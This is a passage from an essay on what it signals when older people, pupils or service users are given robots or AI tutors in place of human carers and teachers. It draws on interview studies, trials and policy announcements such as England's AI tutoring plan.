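Felber, Lipworth and colleagues (2024), in *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, interviewed 67 older people and caregivers in Switzerland and showed them pictures and videos of robots. One nursing-home resident could imagine robots in a factory but could not accept them as replacements for people. This is a rare objection from someone receiving care, though the resident did not say what such a replacement would imply about the people in the home. A relative who helped care for a grandmother described an old person alone in a flat with sensors,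 cameras and a robotic seal, who would be physically fine, "but in the end nobody is interested in you anymore". The relative admitted that this was an exaggeration.

Relatives who install a robot can also signal that it is replacing their own care. One son whom Tian and colleagues interviewed thought his parents would take a robot to mean "I don't want to care about you anymore, here is a robot". But he also thought a robot might help a little if one parent died and left the other alone. Another participant said that even the best professional caregivers might not satisfy parents, because they were not the parents' own children. In families like these, hiring a human caregiver could send some of the same message as installing a robot.

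The strongest opposition came from Arab families in Israel. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, AboJabel and Abo-Rass (2025) interviewed 20 Muslim adults caring for a parent who had difficulty with tasks such as washing or dressing. The researchers told them about Dahlia, a fictional 70-year-old widow whose three children use a robot to help with housework, fetch things and remind her to take her medicine. Eighteen of the 20 firmly opposed using such a robot, even for a few hours. One son said that people who used one "want to throw their parents away". Several would have preferred a paid worker or a nursing home, either of which would at least provide human company.

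These caregivers blamed Dahlia's children and did not look down on Dahlia. They were angry about the robot because they thought a mother deserved better. Neighbours who shared their view might pity Dahlia without respecting her any less. But the caregivers' view could still support a complaint like Hellman's, which depends on what an act conventionally expresses. In a community where nearly everyone sees a robot as abandonment, children who install one express abandonment whether they mean to or not.

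This convention concerns what children owe their parents, so it doesn't apply to a welfare office. If Ruth's council replaced her care worker with a robot, it would break no family duty, but it would have to answer the complaint that it had taken on the job of looking after her and then decided she could do without a person.

Most of the testimony about replacement comes from carers and relatives, who were imagining how someone else would feel. AboJabel and Abo-Rass did not interview the parents, and most of the caregivers they spoke to had never heard of robots that help older people. Professional carers also have their own status to protect. One nurse in the German study said that the robot would lower her profession's value, as if people were saying "Anyone can nurse". She may have been right, but nurses who feel devalued by a robot are not neutral judges of its effect on their patients'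 status.

The trial by Hofstede and colleagues offers a better clue because people in it lived with a robot. Some professional caregivers were glad they no longer had to call their clients every day. Some of the older adults questioned whether the professionals were really using the system, and they particularly appreciated the relatives who did. They seem to have wanted to know that there was a person at the other end of the system.

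### How older people rate robots

Older people sometimes think better of robots than their caregivers do. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues (2023) introduced a humanoid robot called TIAGo to 48 older adults from day-care centres in Poland and 53 caregivers, some still in training. After sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

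| Statement | Older adults | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| The robot should be a companion of the older person | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| The robot should be an assistant of the older person | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| The robot could reduce loneliness and improve mood | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| The robot should accompany its owner in everyday activities | 4.1 | 3.6 |

The gaps were modest, and both groups responded favourably. The older adults also reported more loneliness than the caregivers, so they may have had more to gain from a companion. But the statements did not mention replacing anyone, and a woman who wants a robot to watch television with her could still be hurt if the agency cancels her care worker.

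Caregivers are sometimes more enthusiastic about robots than older people are, as care partners were in an earlier survey by Dosso's team. Caregivers' attitudes may vary because relatives hope a robot will give them some rest, whereas professionals worry that it will take their jobs. Whether caregivers are more enthusiastic than older people or more sceptical, asking them is a poor way to find out what older people feel.

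A robot's good results may depend on the people around it. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) reviews evidence that PARO, a robotic seal, can calm people with dementia and improve their mood. The benefits appear when trained staff run structured sessions, and the review warns against simply leaving the seal in a common room. Residents in these sessions also get a care worker's time, so the results cannot justify buying the seal to replace that time.

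### Calls and companions from the state

People who had little company before could take a public authority's offer of a machine as a sign that someone has thought of them. South Korea has tried this on a large scale with CareCall, an AI system made by the technology company Naver that phones people who live alone. Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*, studied it in Seoul, where 301 people took part in a pilot. The participants were in their 40s to 60s, younger than most people in studies of care robots, and 87 percent received a benefit for people on very low incomes.

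CareCall rang its recipients regularly and talked for two or three minutes about matters such as meals, sleep and exercise. The city also hired 14 part-time workers to monitor the recordings and contact anyone who seemed unwell. Most recipients already got check-up calls from officials, and these continued. CareCall therefore supplemented human contact, even though nearly all its recipients were poor.

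Users told the researchers that the calls eased their loneliness, and they liked talking about their hobbies as well as their health. They also found the system impersonal because it did not follow up on what they had said about their health in earlier calls. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that they heard from people who rarely missed a call, and that those who had dropped out might have been more critical.

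These recipients had reason to think that the city cared about them, because it had added to the help they got and someone would call back if they sounded ill. In an earlier pilot with older people in Busan, 90 percent of users said they felt comforted, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver 'Clova Care Call' Expands to Metropolitan Area Local Governments*. But reports of comfort do not establish that recipients felt the city cared, because someone can enjoy a friendly call and still suspect that the city is using it as a poor substitute for proper help. If Seoul later used CareCall as a reason to stop the officials' calls, the same automated calls could start to send a replacement signal.

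The best-known American example is ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot with a screen. According to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, the robot's makers designed its character to appeal to Americans aged 65 to 100. ElliQ starts conversations, offers games and encourages its owner to contact friends and family. In 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging bought more than 800 of the robots for older residents.

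*Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports that 80 percent of the 173 people in a 30-day study of ElliQ agreed that they felt less lonely. Some were surprised or annoyed when it spoke without being asked. In other studies, people found such behaviour patronising or thought it threatened their independence. This annoyance fits the idea that care from a machine signals need, since a reminder to drink water implies that Ruth might forget. But people differ, and Bill Langlois was delighted with a cat that scolded him.

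The 80 percent figure does not measure whether owners who feel less lonely with ElliQ would have preferred a weekly visitor, or what owners think having the robot implies about them. A widow who had no visitors before may well see a free robot as generous, but one who has just lost her home help may see it as an excuse for ending that help.

### Happy residents and missing respect

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow made an influential case against robot carers in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). They argued that older people need human contact, which robots cannot provide, and that care homes under financial pressure would use robots to save on staff. Even a cleaning robot could do harm, because a cleaner may be one of the few people an older person talks to. A daughter in the Israeli interviews made the same point, saying that when she cleaned her mother's house and left, her mother was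 sad because she had wanted her daughter to talk with her.

The Sparrows' argument that robots will reduce older people's human contact depends on a prediction that institutions will use the time robots save to cut staff hours. Otherwise, a robot that lifts patients could free a nurse to sit and talk with them. The caregivers who stopped making daily calls give the prediction some support, but CareCall's first months in Seoul suggest it doesn't always hold.

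The Sparrows also object that robot companions comfort people by deceiving them. People want others to care about them, and someone who only believes that a robot cares does not have what they wanted. One reply is that many users are not deceived. A Dutch participant in the trial by Hofstede and colleagues said, "You know it is just a robot, but still, the companionship is nice." This reply is weaker for people with dementia, who may not remember what the robot is.

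In a broader reply in 2010, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh considered the demands that care should be felt, good, private and real, and concluded that none of them justified rejecting AI care in general. They do require us to define good care, which a hurried human carer may not provide either. Whether this answers the Sparrows' argument depends on which human care the robot would replace.

Robert Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots in Aged Care* (2016), where he imagined a future in which robots provide all the care for very old people. He called it a dystopia even if the people in it were happy, because he thinks respect and recognition are part of a good life and robots cannot give them. Like Susienka's argument about grave decisions, this one still applies when everyone gets the machine. It therefore doesn't depend on a replacement signal, but it does depend on a theory of welfare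 in which happy people can lack something important without noticing. People who think welfare consists in happiness will reject that theory. Others may accept it but reply that a resident washed by a robot can still get recognition from her friends and family, as long as they keep visiting.

Sparrow accepts the case for robots when older people choose them, but he worries that other people's design decisions will shape what they can choose. Some people have reason to prefer a machine's help with washing or using the toilet, because it spares them embarrassment.

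In *Robots and Human Dignity* (2014), Amanda Sharkey, who studies the ethics of robots, finds "dignity" too vague and turns to the capability approach, which asks what people are able to do and be. A robot that helped an older woman walk to a friend's house would expand her capabilities. A monitoring robot that kept her indoors would reduce them, and so would a companion robot that led her family to visit less often. Sharkey therefore does not give a single verdict on care robots.

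Sharkey's approach can miss replacement signals if it counts only practical abilities. A robot might get Ruth out of the house every day while her neighbours took it as proof that the council had given up on her. Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes being treated as someone of equal worth, without humiliation, so Sharkey's approach can take this problem into account, but it doesn't provide a way to determine whether a particular robot humiliates anyone.

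Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 publications on social robots and found opposing concerns. One is "degradation", the possibility that people will find it humiliating to interact with a robot. Another is the exclusion of people who cannot afford one. If both concerns are sound, an agency could wrong Ruth by giving her a robot or by giving robots only to other people, depending on whether it also sends a care worker.

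### A study that would separate the signals

Researchers would have to vary the robot and the human visits separately to tell a need signal from a replacement signal. Suppose an agency sends care workers to its clients five times a week. Some clients keep all five visits, others drop to two, and half of each group gets a robot. The researchers then ask clients and their neighbours how frail or lonely each client seems, and how much the agency values that client. The table gives invented value ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

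| | Five visits a week | Two visits a week |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Robot | 5.5 | 3.5 |

In this example, losing three visits lowers the score by one point without a robot and by two points with one. The extra point is the effect of replacing the carer with a robot. If the last score were 4.5, clients would resent the lost visits but the robot would make no difference. If it were 5.0, the robot would have made the loss easier to accept, perhaps because clients took it as a sign that the agency had not forgotten them.

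If having a robot signals need, participants answering the other question would rate clients with robots as frailer or lonelier than clients without them, even among those who kept all five visits. The pilot in Seoul resembles the condition with a machine and five visits, so it cannot show what happens when the visits stop. To test for ranking by wealth, the researchers would also have to tell some participants that richer clients had kept their carers.

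Taking care away from frail people for an experiment would be wrong. Assigning clients at random would also spoil the result, because clients who knew that chance had decided would have less reason to think the agency had judged them. Researchers could instead compare districts that had already decided to cut visits and were introducing robots with districts that were cutting visits without introducing them. The districts would differ in other ways, so the researchers should also run an experiment in which onlookers read about clients like Ruth.

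*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults*, an entry in the ISRCTN clinical trial register, describes a South Korean trial of AI calls to people aged 65 or older who already receive government-supported care. The researchers planned to measure satisfaction with the calls after 12 weeks and to interview people about the service. A similar trial could ask everyone, including those who got no AI calls, how much they thought the authorities valued them. The answers would show whether adding AI calls to existing care makes people feel more valued, but not how they would feel if the calls replaced their care worker.

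## AI tutors and robots in schools

The UK government wants schools in England to have AI tutors by the end of 2027. In the January 2026 announcement *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, ministers said the tools could help up to 450,000 pupils a year who get free school meals, a benefit for children from low-income families. Richer children may have private tutors, and the government hopes to bring its AI tools to a similar quality for children whose parents cannot pay for one.

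Care robots mostly go to people because they are old or ill. The tutoring plan fits the four-premise argument more closely, because it openly offers poorer children a machine to do what richer families pay a person to do. The children won't necessarily take this as a judgement on them, and most research on AI tutors has been about learning instead.

### England's plan

The government's case starts from results in GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. According to Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, 25.6 percent of disadvantaged pupils got at least a grade 5, or "strong pass", in English and maths in 2024–25, compared with 52.8 percent of other pupils. Ministers also cited evidence that one-to-one tutoring speeds up a pupil's learning by around five months, and said that children from wealthier families are far more likely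 to get it.

In April, the UK government invited companies to bid for funding in *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. Up to eight will receive £300,000 each to develop tools for pupils aged 13 to 15 and test the tools in schools under teachers' supervision. Funding all eight would cost £2.4 million, or a little over £5 for each of the 450,000 pupils. Running the tools will add to that, but a private tutor can cost a family hundreds or even thousands of pounds a year. The first premise, that human attention is costly and people know it, is hardly in dispute here.

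The government promises that the tools will complement face-to-face teaching, not replace it. It doesn't mention tutors in this promise, though the tools are meant to do their work. Most poorer pupils never had a private tutor, but some had one at school because the government's National Tutoring Programme subsidised tutoring by people between 2020 and 2024. If a school used that money to hire tutors and now gives similar pupils an AI tool, it has replaced a person with a machine, even if it keeps every teacher.

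Education charities and professional bodies replied mainly that nobody yet knows whether the tools will work. Becky Francis, chief executive of the Education Endowment Foundation, which funds trials in English schools, told Chantler-Hicks that "the evidence on AI provision is in its infancy". The five-month figure that ministers used to support their plan for AI tutors came from her foundation's research, but the underlying studies examined tutoring by a teacher, teaching assistant or other adult. The best results came from sessions of about half an hour, three to five times a week, for up to ten weeks.

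Jen Fox of Action Tutoring, a charity that provides human tutors, welcomed the investment but asked for evidence. Susannah Hardyman of the charity Impetus thought AI could spread some of the benefits of tutoring when used alongside people who keep pupils engaged and win their trust. Chantler-Hicks pointed out that it was unclear how involved teachers and tutors would be. None of these replies was about status, and a good enough trial could settle most of the questions they raised. But a pupil could still ask why she had got a machine when her friend had a tutor, even if the trial found large gains in maths.

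### Targeted pupils or whole classes

Neither announcement sets a rule for who in a school will use the tools. In January ministers emphasised pupils on free school meals, but they also said the tools would push the most able pupils further. By April they wanted to make the help available to "all pupils" and expected disadvantaged ones to benefit most. Every company that bids must show how its product will help disadvantaged pupils, but the product could still be one that everyone uses.

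Suppose Leah is 14 and gets free school meals, and her friend Sophie has a private maths tutor. If the school had the whole class use the AI tutor in a maths lesson, Leah's use of it would reveal nothing about her, just as eating a free lunch reveals nothing when every child gets one. Sophie would still have her private tutor, but Leah could put that down to Sophie's parents having more money. She would have little reason to think the school had ranked them.

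If the school instead chose pupils with low marks, it would be telling Leah that she was behind. This might embarrass her, but being given a human tutor for the same reason would embarrass her too. Being chosen for low marks is a need signal, like a robot on an older person's kitchen table.

The worst option for Leah's standing would be to choose pupils by whether they get free meals. Her classmates could work out who was poor from who logged in, and if she was already good at maths, she could not say she was chosen because of low marks. To avoid this, the school could let everyone use the tools, then compare results from its own records to find out whether they help poorer pupils.

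The reason an institution gives for its help can also affect how people take that help. Elizabeth Anderson objected to an imaginary state that sends citizens money with a letter about their unmarketable talents. A government's description of its tools as being for "those who cannot afford private tutors" is a little closer to that letter than a description of them as help with maths. Leah is unlikely to read a press release, but her teacher might repeat the government's reason in class.

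Ministers also expect the tools to let teachers give more attention to pupils who might otherwise fall behind. If they are right, the machine would give Leah more time with her teacher rather than less. Schools could check this by recording how much time teachers spend with pupils on free meals before and after the tools arrive. If that time fell, the promise not to replace teachers would look weaker, even if no teacher had lost a job.

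### How well AI tutors teach

In December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* announced a study that found AI maths teaching fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reported that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. The researchers warned that evidence for AI tutors was lacking, although the government planned to introduce them for disadvantaged students.

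Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan had published a related experiment in the *British Journal of Educational Technology* the month before. According to China Science Daily's *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), they recruited students aged 16 to 18 at one English sixth-form college and randomly assigned them to an AI tutor made by the American non-profit Khan Academy, one-to-one help from a teacher, or a web search engine with its AI features switched off. The students then worked on hard maths questions in two 20-minute rounds. The teachers and the AI tutor gave hints but no answers.

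The students with a teacher solved the most problems, and their ratings of the task's difficulty fell most between rounds. Those with the AI tutor reported more effort in the second round than those with a teacher. Afterwards, 5.8 percent of the teacher group said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2 percent of the AI group and 32 percent of the search group. There were 154 usable questionnaires, so these percentages represent about 3, 10 and 16 students, and a few different answers would change the comparison between teacher and AI considerably. The groups did not differ significantly in how willing they were to take on hard problems later.

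The AI group may have reported more effort because the tutor kept them trying, or because it helped them less and they had to try harder. Downes (2026), commenting on *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* under the same title, suggests that human tutors may be better at motivating and challenging students, or that the machine offers a different kind of support.

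Other research is more favourable to computer tutoring. Brookings, an American think tank, reviewed the research on tutoring with generative AI and concluded that older computer tutoring systems could match human tutors. It recommended combining AI with human teachers. The Education Endowment Foundation reported on a trial of Maths-Whizz, an adaptive maths tutor, in 63 English primary schools. Pupils whose year group could use the programme made about one month's extra progress in maths. They used it for an average of 32 minutes a week, less than the 45 to 60 minutes their schools had encouraged.

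*Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers assigned whole year groups to the programme, and pupils used it in addition to their usual maths teaching. This was a sensible way to measure learning, but it meant that no child got the tutor because of poverty or low marks, so using it could hardly have signalled lower status. The trial's good result is no evidence that children would accept an AI tutor as calmly if the school had picked them out for it.

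Children who are given an AI tutor may not use it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in which American elementary-school pupils had time set aside for an AI reading platform. Some were on their own, and others had an adult beside them who encouraged them but did not teach. Nearly half of those on their own never used the platform, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. The adults raised average use by one to four minutes a week, a large proportional increase on a very small amount.

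These pupils may have ignored the platform because it was dull or because nobody noticed whether they logged in. They may also have concluded that nobody cared, but we can't tell that from the usage figures. The figures do show a practical weakness in any plan that gives poorer children a machine and leaves them to use it alone.

These findings are about learning, effort, stress or use, so they bear on status only indirectly. Leah has less reason to think that the school has given her second best if the AI tutor teaches as well as a person, and more reason if good studies keep finding that it teaches less well and schools keep it for poorer pupils anyway. But a difference in quality does not by itself show that anyone has lowered her standing, since she could get an inferior textbook without taking it personally.

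A larger British trial may settle more of the questions about learning. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) is a registered plan to compare versions of an AI tutor with expert human tutors. One version will have information about a pupil's past performance and earlier misconceptions. The main outcome is a standard maths test, and the researchers will also ask about pupils' confidence, motivation and attitudes to making mistakes. They could add a couple of questions about how much pupils think the school expects of them and whether they would mind their classmates knowing which kind of tutor they had.

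### When parents pay for the machine

Some wealthy parents pay a great deal for their children to learn from software. Alpha School is a network of American private schools that began in Austin, Texas, where it charged $40,000 a year in 2025. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) reports that AI-driven platforms deliver the school's academic lessons and that human supervisors only help pupils navigate the platforms. Pupils spend about two hours a day on academic work and much of the rest of the day in workshops led by these adults, whom Alpha calls guides.

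In December 2024 Arizona's charter-school board approved Unbound Academy, a free, publicly funded online school planned around the same two-hour model. Pennsylvania's education department rejected a similar application the following month, partly because it considered the AI teaching model untested.

Summit Learning was much less welcome in Kansas. Summit, which began as a group of charter schools in California, developed the programme with help from Facebook engineers and offered it to schools for free. Students worked through online lessons and quizzes at their own pace while teachers acted more as mentors. In April 2019 Nellie Bowles reported in the *New York Times* that students in Wellington and McPherson had staged walkouts and sit-ins. In a school district survey of McPherson middle-school parents, 77 percent of those who replied did not want their child in a classroom that used Summit.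 Some Wellington parents took their children out of the public schools.

| | Who chose it | Price to the family | Adults | Who else gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's AI tutors | The government and schools | Free | Teachers stay, but the role of tutors is unclear | The whole class, or only some pupils |
| Alpha School | Parents | $40,000 a year in Austin | Guides in the room all day | Children whose parents can pay |
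| Unbound Academy | Parents | Free | Guides online | Any Arizona child who enrols |
| Summit Learning in Kansas | The school district | Free | Teachers in the room, acting more as mentors | Everyone in the class |

Alpha is good evidence that learning from a machine need not lower anyone's standing. Parents pay to send their children there, so it would be odd to say that the school demeans its pupils compared with children in ordinary classrooms. The pupils also see plenty of adults, and the fee pays for them. Pugh's binary model, in which machines handle the thinking and people handle the feelings, describes Alpha quite well.

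But Alpha differs from England's plan in every column, so we can't tell from it which difference protects its pupils. They may be protected because their parents chose the school, because everybody knows it is expensive, because an adult is always nearby or because the other pupils are rich. Comparing Alpha with Unbound would narrow this down, because parents choose both. If Unbound's pupils felt that they had the cheap version and Alpha's did not, parental choice alone could not explain the difference, which would leave the price, the adults or the classmates to examine.

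The Kansas protests show what can happen when there is no choice. The complaints were largely about long hours on laptops, loneliness, headaches and the loss of ordinary lessons. These concern the quality of the education and how the children were treated. Children could have the same complaints even where every pupil used the same software, as in Kansas, so the complaints don't establish that anyone felt ranked below a classmate.

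A Kansas parent who knew about the Waldorf schools that Bowles contrasted with their child's school might well have felt insulted. But Summit first built its methods for its own pupils in California, so it had not designed them as a lesser education for other people's children.

### One tutor with two labels

When a school uses an AI tutor, its pupils may wonder whether the school cares how they do. Vu, Shi and Hsu tested what difference it makes to label a tutor as AI or human when the teaching stays the same. They recruited 27 students, aged 18 or 19, from introductory programming courses at an American university. Each had two tutoring sessions of about half an hour by text chat, in which they explained in plain English what pieces of Python code did. The researchers told them that one tutor was human and the other was an AI, but the same human did both jobs. To explain the "AI" tutor's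 slow replies, the researchers said they had slowed it down to give students time to think.

The students rated both tutors highly. The table gives the median (middle) score for each label. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the label had no effect.

| What students rated | Maximum score | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for making their own choices | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
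| Feeling competent | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.805 |
| Feeling connected to the tutor | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and the last two rows meet that threshold. But with four independent tests, there is about a 19 percent chance that at least one will pass by luck. Vu and colleagues therefore divided 0.05 by four and required a p-value below 0.0125, which none of the differences met. A study of 27 people can easily miss a real effect, so this doesn't show that the label made no difference.

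In interviews, 11 students questioned whether an AI system could really offer connection or care, which gives some support to the gap in connection. One preferred a person who "has got my back" to a bot that simulated the same support. Another objected to the "AI" tutor typing "haha", since it wasn't actually laughing. The students drew few such distinctions when they discussed the feedback, and 13 remarked on how similar the two tutors were. Experiments on empathy have found a similar split between how people respond to the words and how they respond to the "AI" label.

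Some students may not have believed the labels, which could have shrunk the differences. Several thought the "human" tutor sounded like AI, and the researchers did not check whom the students thought they were talking to. The tutor also knew which label was in use for the first ten students. The researchers hid it after that and found no clear change in the tutor's behavior.

Everyone in this study got both tutors, so nobody had reason to feel passed over. The ratings covered liking, connection and the quality of help. The interview complaint most closely related to status was about something both tutors did. When a session ran long, the tutor offered to give the answer, and three students found this discouraging because it suggested a lack of confidence in them. One said it "made me feel like I wasn't close at all". Two of the three complained about the "AI" tutor and one about the "human".

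A machine tutor may make pupils feel less able through what it does, even if being labelled a machine does little harm. A tutor that gives a pupil the answer too soon may teach her that nobody expects her to find it. Jago and colleagues found that workers managed by an algorithm expected others to see their jobs as simpler and to respect them less. An AI tutor or a human teacher who set only easy exercises for pupils in poor schools could give them a similar impression.

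Pupils may also value praise less when it comes from a machine. Vu and colleagues describe an older study by Lipnevich and Smith in which some students who believed a computer had assessed their essays discounted its praise because they thought it gave everyone the same compliments. A pupil who believes this learns nothing about her own work from the praise.

### Pupils look for the teacher's effort

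Marking pupils' work is a less visible use of AI, because the teacher stays and the pupil may never see the machine. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026), 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, explained which parts of their job they would give to AI. Nine accepted AI drafts or more substantial help with lesson planning. Eleven would not use AI to encourage pupils or support them emotionally.

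Four of the five private-school teachers would let AI draft the marking of quizzes or do most of it, but only one of the six government-school teachers would. The quizzes had answer keys, so the AI's marking would not have been hard to check. Several government-school teachers refused because they expected pupils to look for evidence of the teacher's own effort. One thought pupils would see AI marking as a shortcut. Another, who would use AI only to check marking, expected pupils to think that a teacher who admitted using it did not work hard.

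One of the teachers who refused AI marking had classes of 50 to 70 pupils, while a private-school teacher who accepted it, if it came with a full set of marking criteria, had classes of 6 to 12. Marking 60 quizzes by hand takes far more time than marking ten, so perhaps it shows more care. If teachers acted on what they said, private-school pupils would be more likely to have their quizzes marked by a machine, the reverse of what critics of machine service expect. These pupils would still have a teacher with time for each of them, so they need not take machine marking as a sign that nobody is paying attention.

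The teachers were predicting what pupils would think, and Farooq and colleagues interviewed only one student, from a private school. This student accepted feedback worded by AI if the teacher had read the work and the feedback reflected the teacher's own judgement, but found it unacceptable for a teacher to paste in comments without reading them. The student was less strict than some of the teachers about who had written the sentences.

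A pupil who thinks a teacher took a shortcut is judging the teacher, and will see the shortcut as a sign of their own standing only if they also think the teacher would have made the effort for someone else. One teacher in the study described something similar, predicting that parents who discovered AI-written messages would conclude that the school did not care about their child. If the school sent such messages to every family, parents could still be annoyed, but they could not say it had neglected their child in particular.

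### Robots in the classroom

Classmates can notice a physical robot more easily than software. In *Teachers' Views on the Use of Empathic Robotic Tutors in the Classroom* (2014), Sofia Serholt, Wolmet Barendregt and colleagues interviewed teachers in several European countries about robots that would respond to pupils' emotions. The teachers worried about whether pupils would have fair access to the robot, whether they would break it and whether it would disrupt other activities. The concern about access assumes that children would want to use the robot. If a school has only one, a pupil who works with it may feel favoured and the others may feel left out.

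Serholt and another group of colleagues later held focus groups with European teachers for *The Case of Classroom Robots* (2017). The teachers discussed privacy, what role a robot should have, how it might affect children and who would be responsible for it. These questions concern the effect of robots on children in general, not what children would infer if a school gave robots to some and human teachers to others.

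For *Breakdowns in Children's Interactions with a Robotic Tutor* (2018), Serholt also watched pupils aged 10 to 12 use a robot at a Swedish primary school and looked for moments when the interaction went wrong. The robot failed to notice misunderstandings, gave confusing help and sometimes seemed inconsistent or unfair. A child who feels unfairly treated when the robot misjudges an answer is objecting to its teaching, much as a pupil might object to a strict marker, and need not feel that the school thinks less of them.

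In *Should We Welcome Robot Teachers?* (2016), Amanda Sharkey distinguished robots that replace a class teacher from those that act as companions or let a human teach from a distance. She saw good reasons not to welcome full replacement and was at best cautiously open to companion robots. Her wider ethical objections were that robots could invade children's privacy, deceive them by appearing to care, reduce their contact with people, and control their behaviour without the judgement this requires. She saw a limited place for robots that offer educational experiences children could not otherwise have.

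Almost all of Sharkey's objections would apply in a school where every child had a robot teacher, so someone who accepted them would also object to robot teachers at Alpha School.

None of these studies set out to measure whether pupils felt singled out by being sent to a robot. That would probably depend on how the school used it. In a class where everyone wants a turn, being chosen may briefly raise a child's standing. If the school reserved the robot for children who were behind in reading, or for those who received free meals, their classmates would soon learn what sitting with it meant.

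## When people prefer a machine because it does not judge them

A pupil who is behind in reading may hate her classmates seeing her with a robot and still be relieved that it doesn't sigh when she stumbles. Adults sometimes choose machines for the same reason. If staff habitually look down on someone, replacing them with a machine could spare that person an insult. This is the most serious objection to the third premise, that people who get the machine are worse off for being ranked.

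1. Some people expect staff to look down on them, often because staff have done so before.
2. Contempt from staff hurts these people even when the service itself is good.
3. People feel less judged by a machine than by a person.
4. For some of them, escaping contempt matters more than whatever they lose by getting the machine.

Therefore some people are better off with the machine, even if the institution has ranked them below others.

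People who raise this objection accept that ranking hurts. In terms of the stigma model, they claim that many people are like Carl, for whom the machine removes more shame than it adds. The objection does not refute Hellman's view, since she thinks an act can demean people who do not mind it. But critics who say that machine service harms its recipients would have to make an exception for anyone who benefits overall.

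### Embarrassing errands

Research on shopping supports the third step well. Jianna Jin, Jesse Walker and Rebecca Walker Reczek asked 386 undergraduates to imagine choosing between two online pharmacies, one with human staff and one with chatbots. Grabmeier (2024) reports in *When consumers would prefer a chatbot over a person* that 91 percent chose the human staff when buying hay fever medicine, but 81 percent chose the chatbots when buying diarrhoea medicine.

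The same team had people chat about skincare with an agent described as either a chatbot or a human. Sixty-two percent of those who thought they were talking to a chatbot gave their email address in return for a free sample, compared with 38 percent of those who thought it was a person. *Why would shoppers prefer chatbots to humans* (Dolan, 2024) lists 595 participants. The researchers chose people who cared strongly about making a good impression with their skin, so the gap might be smaller among others.

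Walker attributes the relief to people's belief that chatbots are less able to feel emotions or form opinions of them. In an experiment with 1,501 people, participants were more willing to receive information about diarrhoea medicine from a chatbot than from a person, but the difference shrank when the chatbot seemed more human, with a cartoon face and a greeting that said how excited it was to see them. In two other experiments, participants were not told whether the agent was a chatbot or a person. Women buying a lubricant were more likely to assume it was human than women buying body lotion, apparently because they were bracing themselves for embarrassment. A company that does not tell customers they are talking to a chatbot therefore loses much of this benefit.

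Studies of robots have found similar results. *Robots do not judge* (Holthöwer and van Doorn, 2022) reports five experiments, including a real advertising campaign on Facebook in which users were more likely to click on an advertisement for an embarrassing service if it showed a robot instead of a human provider. In another experiment, people who had made a mistake were more willing to accept an alternative offer from a robot than from a person. A claimant who has filled in a benefits form wrongly is in much the same position.

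SERVSIG's *Can robots be better than humans* (2021) describes research on clinics in which people expected to feel more comfortable telling a robot receptionist about an embarrassing condition than telling a human one. The academic article, *Service robots, agency and embarrassing service encounters*, attributes this partly to a belief that robots have less agency, meaning less capacity to form intentions and opinions. If so, the relief may fade for people who talk every day to a chatbot that seems to have opinions, because they may start to wonder what it thinks of them.

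People may also tell a machine more. In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an on-screen interviewer, telling some that a computer was running it and others that a person was. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves. This matters in medicine because a patient who hides a symptom may get the wrong treatment.

But embarrassment is different from low status. A wealthy man may blush at buying the same medicine, and nobody in these experiments had reason to think the staff despised people like them. The results show that some tasks are easier with a machine, whoever the customer is.

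### Shoppers who expect staff to size them up

*The Impact of Consumer Socioeconomic Status on Their Preferences* (Zhong, Xia and Gao, 2025) reports four studies of luxury shopping. People of low socioeconomic status worried more about how human staff would judge them, and this led them to prefer robots. People of high status expected better treatment from human staff, but that did not make them prefer humans to robots.

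This is direct evidence that some low-status people want a machine because of their status, and it fits what Allen and colleagues heard from low-income patients.

However, the preference weakened when the shop was in a neighbourhood that matched the shoppers' own status. Apparently they minded the staff of a shop where they felt out of place, rather than human staff in general, so we should not expect the same preference at a community clinic whose staff and patients live in the same neighbourhood. Contempt from staff may matter more to patients than to shoppers, because shoppers can walk out of a luxury shop but patients often cannot choose another clinic.

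### Washing and dressing

Older people who need help washing have to let someone they may hardly know see them naked. Mihailov and Wangmo (2025), in *Does Humanness Matter*, draw on the same 67 Swiss interviews as Felber and colleagues, 27 of them with older people. One older woman said she would rather have a robot bathe her than the many different caregivers who saw her in such a vulnerable state. A relative pointed out that men with advanced dementia can still feel ashamed when women wash them, and asked why the robot Pepper shouldn't lather their backs.

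Mihailov and Wangmo argue that "human" can either describe what people are like or set a standard for how they should behave. A carer who mocks a resident is human in the descriptive sense but falls short of the standard. So when a robot reduces human contact, we cannot tell whether care has become worse without knowing what that contact was like.

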